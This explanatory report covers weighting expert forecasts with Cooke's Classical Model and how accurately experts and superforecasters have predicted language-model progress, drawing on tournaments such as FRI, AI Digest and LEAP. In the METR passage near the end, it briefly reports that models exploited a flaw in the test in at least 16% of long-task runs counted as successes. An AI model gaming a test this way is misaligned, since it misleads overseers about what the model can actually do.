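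Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, set out the calculation. It starts with the relative entropy, which measures how far the observed shares are from the expected ones:

I(*s*, *p*) = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

Here *p* is the list of expected shares (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05) and *s* is the list of observed shares. An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. The sum is 0 if the two lists match, and it grows as they differ more. The organiser multiplies it by twice the number of questions, then uses the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom to find the probability of a value at least that large. This probability is the statistical accuracy score, which runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

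An expert can get a good accuracy score with ranges so wide that they are useless, so the method also has an information score. For each question, the organiser sets a background range. By default it just covers all the experts' quantiles and the true answer, if known, plus 10% at each end. For percentages it can simply be 0 to 100. The score compares the expert's distribution with one spread evenly over that range:

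Information = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the share of the background range that interval *i* covers. In the benefits agency's case, an expert might give quantiles of 5%, 15% and 25% for the share of reworded claims that the model will decide wrongly, which scores about 1.2. Another expert who gives 30%, 50% and 70% scores 0.55. Narrow ranges usually score higher, but Hanea and Nane show that width isn't the only factor. Quantiles of 15%, 17% and 75% score about the same as 40%, 50% and 60%, because the first set puts nearly half of the probability between 15% and 17%.

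Experts whose accuracy score reaches a cutoff get a weight proportional to that score multiplied by their average information score. Experts below the cutoff get a weight of zero. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. To choose the cutoff, the organiser tries each expert's accuracy score in turn, treats each resulting combination as if it were another expert, and keeps the cutoff whose combination does best on the calibration questions. Cooke proved that with the cutoff, over a long series of questions, experts maximise their expected weight by stating what they really believe.

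### Two experts and ten questions

Suppose the agency asks two experts ten calibration questions about how well new language models will score on various tests. Expert A gives wide ranges, while Expert B gives narrow ones and underestimates progress, so five of the ten true answers fall above B's 95% quantile.

| | Below 5% | 5–50% | 50–95% | Above 95% | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
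|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | | | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.497 | 99.8% |
| Expert B | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.0006 | 1.5 | 0.0009 | 0.2% |

For A, the relative entropy is 2 × 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45), or 0.139 − 0.094 = 0.044. Multiplying the unrounded figure by 20 gives 0.89. A's score is the chi-square probability of a value at least that large, which is 0.83. No one can score higher with ten questions, because a perfect match would put half a true answer in each 5% interval, and the counts must be whole numbers. A score of 1 requires at least 20 questions.

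For B, the sum is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.05), or −0.162 − 0.122 + 1.151 = 0.867. Multiplying by 20 gives 17.35, and the probability is 0.0006. B's information score is two and a half times A's, but its accuracy score is about 1,400 times lower. Within real panels, too, information scores typically differ by a factor of about three, and accuracy scores by several factors of ten.

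Now suppose A gives a 40% chance that the model will misjudge fewer than a tenth of the reworded claims, and B gives a 5% chance. With equal weights, the combined probability is 22.5%. With performance weights, it is just under 40%, because B's estimate gets almost no weight.

### Whether one expert should have nearly all the weight

This concentration makes sense if B will underestimate the models again on the target question, because averaging in B's forecast would then make the combined forecast worse.

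Performance weighting commonly gives some experts zero weight. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, report that a single expert received all the weight in 15 of the first 45 panels with calibration questions. They tell clients that "zero weight does not mean zero value". In their view, other experts have usually already contributed what an unweighted expert knows, and the organiser can use the unweighted experts to check how much the result depends on any one person.

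Colson and Cooke describe a panel on invasive species in the Great Lakes where giving all the weight to two of the nine experts mainly narrowed the uncertainty ranges. The experts answered 13 calibration questions about matters such as fish catches, and the government later published the true figures. Two experts received 65% and 35% of the weight, and the other seven received none. The medians for the target questions were similar to those from equal weighting, but the equally weighted ranges were 34% wider on average.

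Performance scores don't reflect an expert's reasons, so a developer who has seen an unreleased model but is bad at giving quantiles could get no weight. The organiser can keep such knowledge by having the experts discuss the question first and weighting only the estimates they make afterwards, as in the full IDEA procedure.

The weights can also depend on a few near misses. If two of the five true answers above B's range had fallen just inside it, B's accuracy score would have been 0.036 and B's weight about 10%.

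The calculation assumes that the ten questions are independent, which is doubtful if they all concern language models. One unexpectedly good model could push five test scores above B's ranges, and the method would count one mistake five times. Cooke and Goossens handled a similar problem in a study of Dutch flood defences by counting 47 related questions as ten. Counting B's ten questions as five would raise B's accuracy score to 0.034 and B's weight to about 8%. A would still have most of the weight, but the organiser should not read the 99.8% as near certainty that A is the better forecaster.

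### How well performance weights have done

*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) covers 49 studies conducted after 2006, with 516 experts. All the experts had credentials in their subjects, but most gave quantiles that fitted the facts badly. Only 133 had an accuracy score above 0.05, the usual threshold in hypothesis tests.

Equal weighting corrects much of the experts' overconfidence. When experts give narrow ranges in different places, averaging their distributions produces a wider one that is more likely to include the truth. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, every equally weighted combination had an accuracy score of at least 0.04. Performance weighting therefore has to improve on a forecast that is already fairly accurate but vague.

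On the calibration questions themselves, performance weights scored higher than equal weights on accuracy in 26 of the 33 studies, on information in 32, and on the product of the two in 31. But these comparisons are in-sample, meaning that the organiser chose the weights and the cutoff using the same questions. This favours performance weighting, because equal weighting has nothing to adjust.

Out-of-sample comparisons are fairer. Researchers set the weights using 80% of the calibration questions and test the combination on the rest. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose the eight that set the weights, and they average the results over all 45. Cooke and colleagues found that performance weighting had the higher product in 42 of the 49 studies, which would happen by chance less than one time in a million.

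The advantage came entirely from the information score. Performance weighting was considerably more informative than equal weighting but slightly less accurate, with an average accuracy score of 0.43 compared with 0.54. It does better overall if success is measured by the product of the two scores, which is the Classical Model's own measure. A government that would suffer badly if the truth fell outside the estimated range might reasonably prefer equal weights.

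The benefit also varies between panels. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, describe a study on surgical procedures in which the performance-weighted product was 1.7 times the equally weighted one in-sample but less than half of it out-of-sample. They suggest that organisers could run the out-of-sample test on their own panel and use equal weights if performance weights score lower.

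Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that good out-of-sample results support performance weighting as a method, but not a particular set of weights. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts, eight received some weight in at least one of the 560 ways of dividing the 16 questions. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which questions the researchers left out. Cooke and colleagues also found that performance weighting had a larger advantage over equal weighting in panels where one expert had all the weight, probably because those panels included an unusually good expert.

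#### Testing whether the differences are luck

Some experts will do better than others by chance, so Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between them were larger than luck would produce. They created imaginary experts by shuffling the real experts' answers to each question within a panel, which spreads one person's repeated mistakes over the whole panel. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 panels. If the differences were only luck, the real panel's average accuracy score should have been higher than 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three panels, but it was higher in 20.

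That is good evidence that some experts are consistently better than others at giving quantiles, at least within one set of questions. Cooke and colleagues argue that it also refutes equal weighting, which they say assumes that experts don't differ. But an organiser can believe that experts differ and still doubt that ten questions are enough to measure by how much, in which case equal weights may be the more cautious choice.

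#### The 58%, 43% and 29% improvements

Cooke and colleagues also measured how close the medians came to the truth. They report that other forecasts were 58%, 43% and 29% closer than the plain average of the experts' medians. These figures are easy to misread because they give the reduction in error as a percentage of the smaller error. If the plain average missed by 158 and another forecast by 100, they call the second 58% closer, although its error is only 37% smaller.

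| Forecast | Reported improvement on the baseline | Fall in the error |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the performance-weighted distribution | 58% | 37% |
| Performance-weighted average of the medians | 43% | 30% |
| Median of the equally weighted distribution | 29% | 22% |

The 58% figure combines the effects of using performance weights and of averaging whole distributions instead of medians. The last row shows that averaging distributions helps even with equal weights. When both methods average distributions, the equally weighted median misses by about 1.22 times as much as the performance-weighted one (1.58/1.29), so the weights alone reduce the error by about 18%. The 43% figure also isolates the effect of the weights, since both methods average medians. All of these results are in-sample, so the improvement on new questions is probably smaller.

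Justin Eggstaff and colleagues came closer to a fair test of medians by using questions that had not helped to set the weights. Colson and Cooke report that, in this study, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of 75 million predictions. These predictions come from repeatedly dividing the questions in a few dozen studies, so they provide much less evidence than 75 million independent predictions would.

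The method's scores don't measure how close medians are to the truth. In a study of Dutch office rents, the performance-weighted combination had a much better accuracy score than the equally weighted one, but the equally weighted medians were slightly closer to the true rents. An agency that needs a single best guess should directly check how far the medians are from the true values.

### The critics and the replies

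In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen questioned whether performance weights would still help on new questions. He removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested the combination on the removed question. Performance weighting did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng then found a significant advantage in an analysis of 28 studies, but no significant difference in a later analysis of 40.

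Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the two deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the tester removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combination gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. If the tester removes a head instead, the second expert gets the greater weight, and the missing head also gets a 32% chance. Over ten tosses, the combination therefore gives the actual results about a hundredth of the probability that equal weights would.

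The removal test's bias greatly exaggerates the loss, but part of the loss is real. Weights based on one extra head would also do worse than equal weights on new tosses, giving five new heads and five new tails about half the probability that equal weights give. In Colson and Cooke's out-of-sample test, which removes a fifth of the questions, performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies.

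Cooke co-authored much of the favourable evidence, so tests by others are valuable. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, applied the Classical Model to forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef from 58 experts in eight groups. The median product was 0.41 with equal weights and 0.50 to 0.60 with performance weights that used an optimised cutoff. The accuracy scores were about the same, and the gain came from more informative distributions. Hemming and colleagues call the improvement modest and warn that it is not guaranteed in other cases. The comparison was also in-sample.

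In 2015, the psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe raised a more basic objection: they doubted that anyone can construct a reliable and valid measure of what experts know, so they expected little benefit from unequal weights. They also worried that testing experts might alienate them. Cooke replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that they had ignored the extensive public data on experts' performance. Bolger and Rowe responded in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experiments could show whether unequal weighting is useful.

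Both sides have a point. The shuffling test, published later, suggests that the scores are reliable enough to detect real differences between experts. It doesn't show that those differences carry over to the target questions, and researchers can rarely check whether they do. According to Colson and Cooke, the answers to the target questions became known in only two of the first 45 studies.

An expert may also get a good accuracy score without knowing much. In one of those early studies, traders forecast the next day's opening price on the Amsterdam Stock Exchange. Their best accuracy score was 0.95, but they predicted the price no better than a simple historical average did. They knew how uncertain the price was but nothing useful about where it would go. An AI expert could likewise give well-calibrated ranges for benchmark scores by extending past trends, without understanding when a trend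 might break.

Cooke and Goossens respond to the worry that testing alienates experts by saying that, in their experience, experts overwhelmingly support it. But these experts had agreed to take part, and people who dislike tests may have declined. In the published reports, the organisers name the experts without linking them to their answers, which should make experts more willing to be tested. An AI company may still be reluctant to let its chief scientist take part, because a poor score could reduce the scientist's weight to zero.

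Hanea and Nane support the method but warn about small sets of questions. They compare two experts who gave identical ranges for ten questions but differed on four medians. The expert whose medians matched the truth on those four questions scored 0.39, and the other scored 0.83, because the method counts a true answer equal to the median as falling below it. Hanea and Nane advise against treating such differences as meaningful when both scores are well above 0.05. But the weights are proportional to the scores, so the expert who scored 0.83 would get more than twice the influence of the other.

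The chi-square calculation is also only approximate with so few questions. Expert A's counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1 are the closest that ten questions can come to the expected shares, so the exact probability of counts at least this far from those shares is 1, not 0.83. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 calibration questions when there are no more than 35 target questions and the panel has at least a day. In the reef study, which had 13 questions, the best possible score was 0.93, and one more true answer outside the range reduced it to 0.53.

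### Citations, peer ratings and self-rated confidence

Evidence suggests that reputation is a poor substitute for good calibration questions when weighting experts. Colson and Cooke cite a study in which weights based on scientific citations could produce combined judgments with "unacceptably low" accuracy scores. Citations measure how much other researchers use someone's work, and they favour people with long publication records. In AI, they would also disadvantage company researchers who cannot publish their best results.

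A review of six panels found that experts' ratings of one another were correlated with experience and publications but not with performance, even though colleagues can see abilities that a publication list does not show. Another study, by Willy Aspinall and Cooke, found that peer rankings did not match performance rankings either. In a field with opposing camps, each side may also rate its own members highly, which would give the larger camp the most weight.

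Self-rated confidence is the easiest measure to collect. In the reef study, some individuals did better than their group's combined forecast, but Hemming and colleagues could not have identified them from self-ratings, peer recommendations or years of experience. In the 2022 survey of language researchers, the most confident respondents guessed worst. Weighting by confidence also encourages people to exaggerate it.

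The Classical Model has a safer way to use confidence, called item weights. An expert's accuracy score stays the same, but the organiser uses their information score for each question instead of their average across all questions. Experts who know little about a question can give a wide range to reduce their influence on that answer. Exaggerating confidence is risky because narrow ranges miss the truth more often, which lowers the accuracy score. Across the 74 studies Hanea and Nane analysed, item weights gave a higher information score than fixed weights in 57%, but a higher accuracy score in only 21%. For the benefits agency, item weights would let a caseworker have more influence on questions about how claimants write than on questions about what next year's models can do.

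### Use on language models

None of the 45 panels in the first database or the 49 in the later one forecast the capabilities of language models. The closest subjects are information security, terrorism and geopolitics. The later list ends in 2019, before governments paid much attention to language models, so a more recent panel may have covered them. The large AI surveys have not used the full method. Katja Grace's team weighted respondents equally, and LEAP weights them for representativeness rather than accuracy.

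The Classical Model would also require a different kind of study. Cooke and colleagues discourage sending questionnaires to large numbers of experts when the aim is to measure uncertainty. They prefer individual interviews or supervised meetings, with an analyst who understands the statistics and can explain them to the experts and the client. Cooke and Goossens estimate that most studies take one to three person-months of work. The panel can be small; most in the later database had fewer than 15 experts.

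If the agency can find suitable calibration questions about language models, it can compare performance weights with equal weights before choosing between them. It can agree with the experts beforehand on how to compare the two combinations, including an out-of-sample test, and publish both results. Cooke and Goossens themselves see no scientific objection to using equal weights if that combination has an acceptable accuracy score.

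## How accurate experts have been about language model progress

To weight experts by performance, the organiser needs questions with answers they can check, and forecasts about AI have begun to supply them. Most of these forecasts come from open competitions and large surveys, and they cover things like benchmark scores, company revenue and unsolved mathematical problems. Many give the probability that an event will happen. A common measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

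### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* evaluates forecasts from a tournament held between June and October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer.

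Three of these concerned benchmarks for language models. MATH consists of competition problems for school students, MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. A fourth concerned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

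| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three benchmarks, these figures are presumably the chance of a score at least as high as the one achieved, since any exact score would have been very unlikely. On that reading, the experts were barely wrong about QuALITY, because the result fell near the middle of what they expected, and the superforecasters' 7.2% for MMLU means the result was near the top of the range they thought plausible.

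On the olympiad question, a forecaster who gave 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95, and one who gave 8.6% has a score of 0.84. The experts did better, but a forecast of 50% would have easily beaten both groups. The four results are weaker evidence than four independent surprises would be, because the same advances in training probably contributed to all of them.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The experts were more accurate on AI, however. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, but the superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines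 that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

Perhaps specialists tend to expect more of the technologies they study. That would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI, which exceeded expectations, and less accurate for green hydrogen, which fell short. An organiser who needs forecasts about language models should look at the AI questions separately, though four questions are too few to show that AI experts are generally better at forecasting AI.

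Educated members of the public did much worse than either group, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose steeply.

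The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 84th. But there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend.

The institute also tested whether people with good short-run records hold particular views about long-run dangers. It sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. There were only 38 questions, many of them about other subjects, so the scores are an imprecise measure of skill at forecasting AI, and the analysis could have missed a real link. For now, a government cannot use these scores to decide whether the worried or the sceptical participants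 are right about extinction.

More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

### One-year forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited people around the start of 2025 to forecast that year's AI progress. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Most of the 421 respondents found the survey on social media or in the AI Digest's newsletter. Nearly three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less.

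Their views were far from typical of the field. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, while Katja Grace's 2023 survey had put the even chance at 2047. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. On benchmarks, their median forecasts for the end of 2025 did well:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
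|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 (later 0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55% (later 71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% (later 24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

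The "later" scores were the best scores known after OpenAI announced its model o3. The AI Digest added them to the survey several weeks after it opened, so some respondents had much better information than others. On FrontierMath, o3 had already made more than half of the year's progress. Anyone who saw the updated score only had to predict a rise of about 17 points, which makes the nearly perfect median forecast less impressive.

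The OSWorld forecast was also further off than it first appeared. Epoch AI called it fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%, but that score later rose to 72.6%. The RE-Bench result may be too low as well, because it comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and some other strong models had not been evaluated.

Forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, by 20 points. Epoch AI suggests two causes, based on the few dozen respondents who explained their forecasts. Some relied on a feeling that the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test because the scores might attract scrutiny.

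Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified by about seven points. Epoch AI found their reasoning sound and doubted that faulty problems had held scores down to about 80%. In February 2026, however, OpenAI said that many of the benchmark tests it had audited rejected correct solutions, which Epoch AI later noted in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). The forecasters may have judged the models' abilities correctly but failed to account for flaws in the benchmark.

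#### Revenue, risk ratings and public concern

Respondents did worse on questions about the world outside benchmarks. They forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together have annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. The forecast was too low partly because the survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to $19.2 billion at most even from the correct starting figure, and it grew nearly fivefold.

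Respondents made the opposite error about public opinion, overestimating how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2%, and the actual figure was about 0.6%.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers from its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that respondents would have scored by answering 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, has no answer because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

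According to Epoch AI, many respondents had argued correctly that models would struggle to invent truly new weapons, but overlooked the rating's other condition, that models meaningfully help people with only basic training. Biosecurity experts have also underestimated progress. In a study that the Forecasting Research Institute released in July 2025, most had expected AI to cross a particular threshold of ability after 2030, but it had done so early in 2025.

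#### Short and long timelines

People who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 tended to forecast higher scores on benchmarks such as FrontierMath than the rest did. Those with longer timelines were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

People who think general intelligence is far off don't necessarily expect benchmark scores to rise slowly. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that general intelligence will take decades because benchmarks are a poor guide to how close AI is to replacing human workers. If Erdil and someone who expects general intelligence by 2031 both forecast a score of 40% on FrontierMath, the result can show how well they forecast benchmarks, but not which of them is right about general intelligence.

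### An earlier tournament with two opposite biases

In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had a clear answer. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no overall bias in the forecasts, but only because opposite errors cancelled out. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though this could have been chance.

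These forecasters did not do well overall. Metaculus scores forecasts of quantities on a logarithmic scale, where spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero. About 70% of the tournament's forecasts scored above zero. The tournament's average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site. When a forecast was too optimistic, the truth was more often below its 10% quantile than between its 10% and 50% quantiles. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, the truth would have fallen between those two quantiles four times as often as below the 10% quantile.

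Prieto is wary of concluding that AI does better than people expect on tests and worse in the world, since some of the measures that weren't tests had little to do with AI. The ranking of the 500 most powerful supercomputers, for instance, mostly covers machines that run scientific simulations. Most of the questions also resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The revenue of AI companies in 2025 is a large exception to the pattern.

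Prieto found no difference in accuracy between forecasts made less than a year ahead and those made about two years ahead, so the AI Digest's one-year horizon may not explain its better results. Other possible explanations are that the people who answered its survey followed the subject closely, and that by 2025 forecasters had seen how quickly language models could improve.

### LEAP's first results

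Most of LEAP's questions concern 2027 and later, but results have already exceeded some of the forecasts. In November and December 2025, panelists forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* gives a median expert forecast of 14% for 2026. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the median forecast for the end of 2030. The institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher, regardless of later problem sets.

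However, the set contained only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment below the institute's post, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. When the panelists made their forecasts, each of the four leading models had solved one problem, though between them they had solved three different ones. A model that solves a fifth of such problems on average would solve at least five out of 15 about one time in six. The best score on the market is also the highest of many attempts, so luck is more likely to have raised it. Forecasters should have allowed for this, so the result still counts against them, but it doesn't show that AI made five years of progress in a few weeks.

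A second comparison uses METR's estimate of the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which METR reports alongside the length for 50%. In the survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP's panelists forecast the highest 80% figure that any model would reach by the end of the year. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

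On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this was already within the range of the panel's medians, with more than seven months of the year left. It was above the public's median and 18 minutes below the experts'.

The median expert seems to have gone wrong by expecting progress to slow down. Going from 1.5 hours in late April to 3.4 hours at the end of December means doubling about every seven months. That matches METR's average pace since 2019, but Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate of the recent doubling time as about 129 days. It also reports that the trends for 50% and 80% success are very similar. Doubling every 129 days would have brought the figure to about 5.9 hours by the end of the year, even without the jump to Mythos.

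The final score will depend on what METR can measure. In October 2026, Metavert noted that METR had published no 80% figure for newer leading models. It also reported that, on tasks longer than eight hours, a review found that the model had exploited a flaw in the test in at least 16% of the runs counted as successes. A forecaster who expected rapid progress could therefore be right about the models without a METR figure to confirm it.

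### A 10% chance of a Millennium Prize Problem

By the summer of 2025, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. In August and September of that year, LEAP asked experts for the probability that AI would solve or substantially help solve another. The median expert gave 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. For 2027, the middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 3% to 20%, and only a tenth of the experts gave more than about 45%. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

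Experts with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians might solve one of the Millennium problems within a year or a year and a half. They also cited the olympiad gold medals. Experts with low forecasts replied that a gifted student can solve an olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. One quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025, "We're very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about these problems. Several thought that language models would need an entirely new architecture to produce the new concepts required.

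AI then solved two of the problems within three months. In September 2026 it produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Quanta Magazine reported that the solution had passed a formal check in Lean. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The 10% looks much too low as a judgment about what AI could do in mathematics, and the belief that a new architecture was necessary looks wrong.

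#### Whether the question has resolved

The answer to LEAP's question can also depend on institutional reporting and expert judgment. Under the rules that Murphy and colleagues published, it resolves "Yes" after credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI has found a solution, or that humans have found one and testify that AI helped substantially. The help counts as substantial if most of a panel of five specialist mathematicians agree that AI's part was original, important and "likely could not have been produced without the AI." Without a credible report from the institute, the question resolves "No".

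The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) called the announcement that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis "had been found and formally verified" a moment of enormous historic significance. A lenient judge could treat this as the report that the rules require, but a strict one could object that the institute was describing Levent Alpöge's announcement, not confirming the solution itself. The institute also said that the journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous, and it defended an unhurried evaluation.

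The Clay Mathematics Institute cannot award the prize by the first deadline. It considers a solution only after publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Even if a journal had published the Riemann proof on the day of its release, the wait would have lasted until November 2028. Many LEAP panelists with low forecasts had cited this rule and concluded that a "Yes" by 2027 was almost impossible. But LEAP's rules require only a report that someone has found a solution, so those panelists were forecasting a stricter question than the one LEAP asked.

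As of early December 2026, the first part of the question could still go either way, with almost 13 months left for the Clay Mathematics Institute to say something clearer. The possible scores are:

| Forecast for the end of 2027 | Brier score if "Yes" | Brier score if "No" | Log penalty if "Yes" | Log penalty if "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.94 | 0.001 | 3.51 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
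| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The log penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower is better, as with the Brier score, but the log penalty is more severe for confident mistakes. On both measures, the 50% forecaster scores much better than the 10% forecaster if the judges say "Yes", and worse if they say "No". If *q* is the chance that the judges will say "Yes", the 10% forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.81*q* + 0.01(1 − *q*), or 0.01 + 0.8*q*. This is better than the 50% forecaster's 0.25 whenever *q* is below 30%.

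A forecaster who thought AI would probably solve a famous problem, but that the institute would take years to confirm it, could reasonably have written 10%, and so could one who thought the mathematics was too hard for AI. If the answer is "No", both will score 0.01, although only the first understood what AI could do. The 2030 deadline should test the forecasts better because it gives the institute more time to reach a verdict.

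Forecasts on Metaculus show how much such conditions matter. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) depends on who solves the next problem, with no deadline as near as 2027. In late 2025 its 230 forecasters gave AI a 38% chance. Because that question is easier to satisfy than LEAP's, 38% is not clearly a better forecast than LEAP's 10%. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters had a median date of December 2035. The Riemann proof probably won't settle that question even after publication, because Alpöge guided the early part of the work.

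### Errors that all groups share

Since 2022, forecasters' most consistent error has been underestimating what AI would achieve on hard, well-defined technical tasks. Superforecasters and AI experts both did so in the tournament, and the median expert, superforecaster and member of the public all seem to have done so when forecasting task length in 2026. Adding more of the same kinds of people to a panel would not have helped much. Averaging the two groups' olympiad forecasts, for example, gives about 5%, a very poor forecast of something that happened.

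Some forecasts have been too high, and raising them to correct for the usual bias would have made them worse. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by that summer. In a forum thread started by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, a commenter noted in August that the best score was about 75%. Another pointed out that one of the scenario's curves put METR's 80% task length at four hours by the end of 2025, while the figure for GPT-5, released that August, was 25 minutes. By April 2026 the best figure was 1.5 hours.

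Forecasts of too little progress and of too much may both come from relying on a general impression of how fast AI is moving. Some respondents thought Cybench looked hard and forecast too little progress, while *AI 2027* assumed progress would accelerate and forecast too much. In the 2022 tournament, neither the individual forecasters nor their combined median did better than extending the trend. The recent trend would probably also have improved LEAP's forecasts of task length, though it could not have been used to forecast the date of the Riemann proof.

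### What separates good forecasters from poor ones

A person's profession or general outlook on AI has been a weak guide to accuracy. Experts and superforecasters tied across the whole tournament, and people with short and long timelines tied in the AI Digest's survey. The clearest differences came from effort and care. Some respondents forecast an average RE-Bench score above the maximum possible, about 1.82, which they could have worked out from information in the survey. Epoch AI suspects they hadn't considered the limit. Others started from an out-of-date score, or missed half of the condition for a higher weapons rating.

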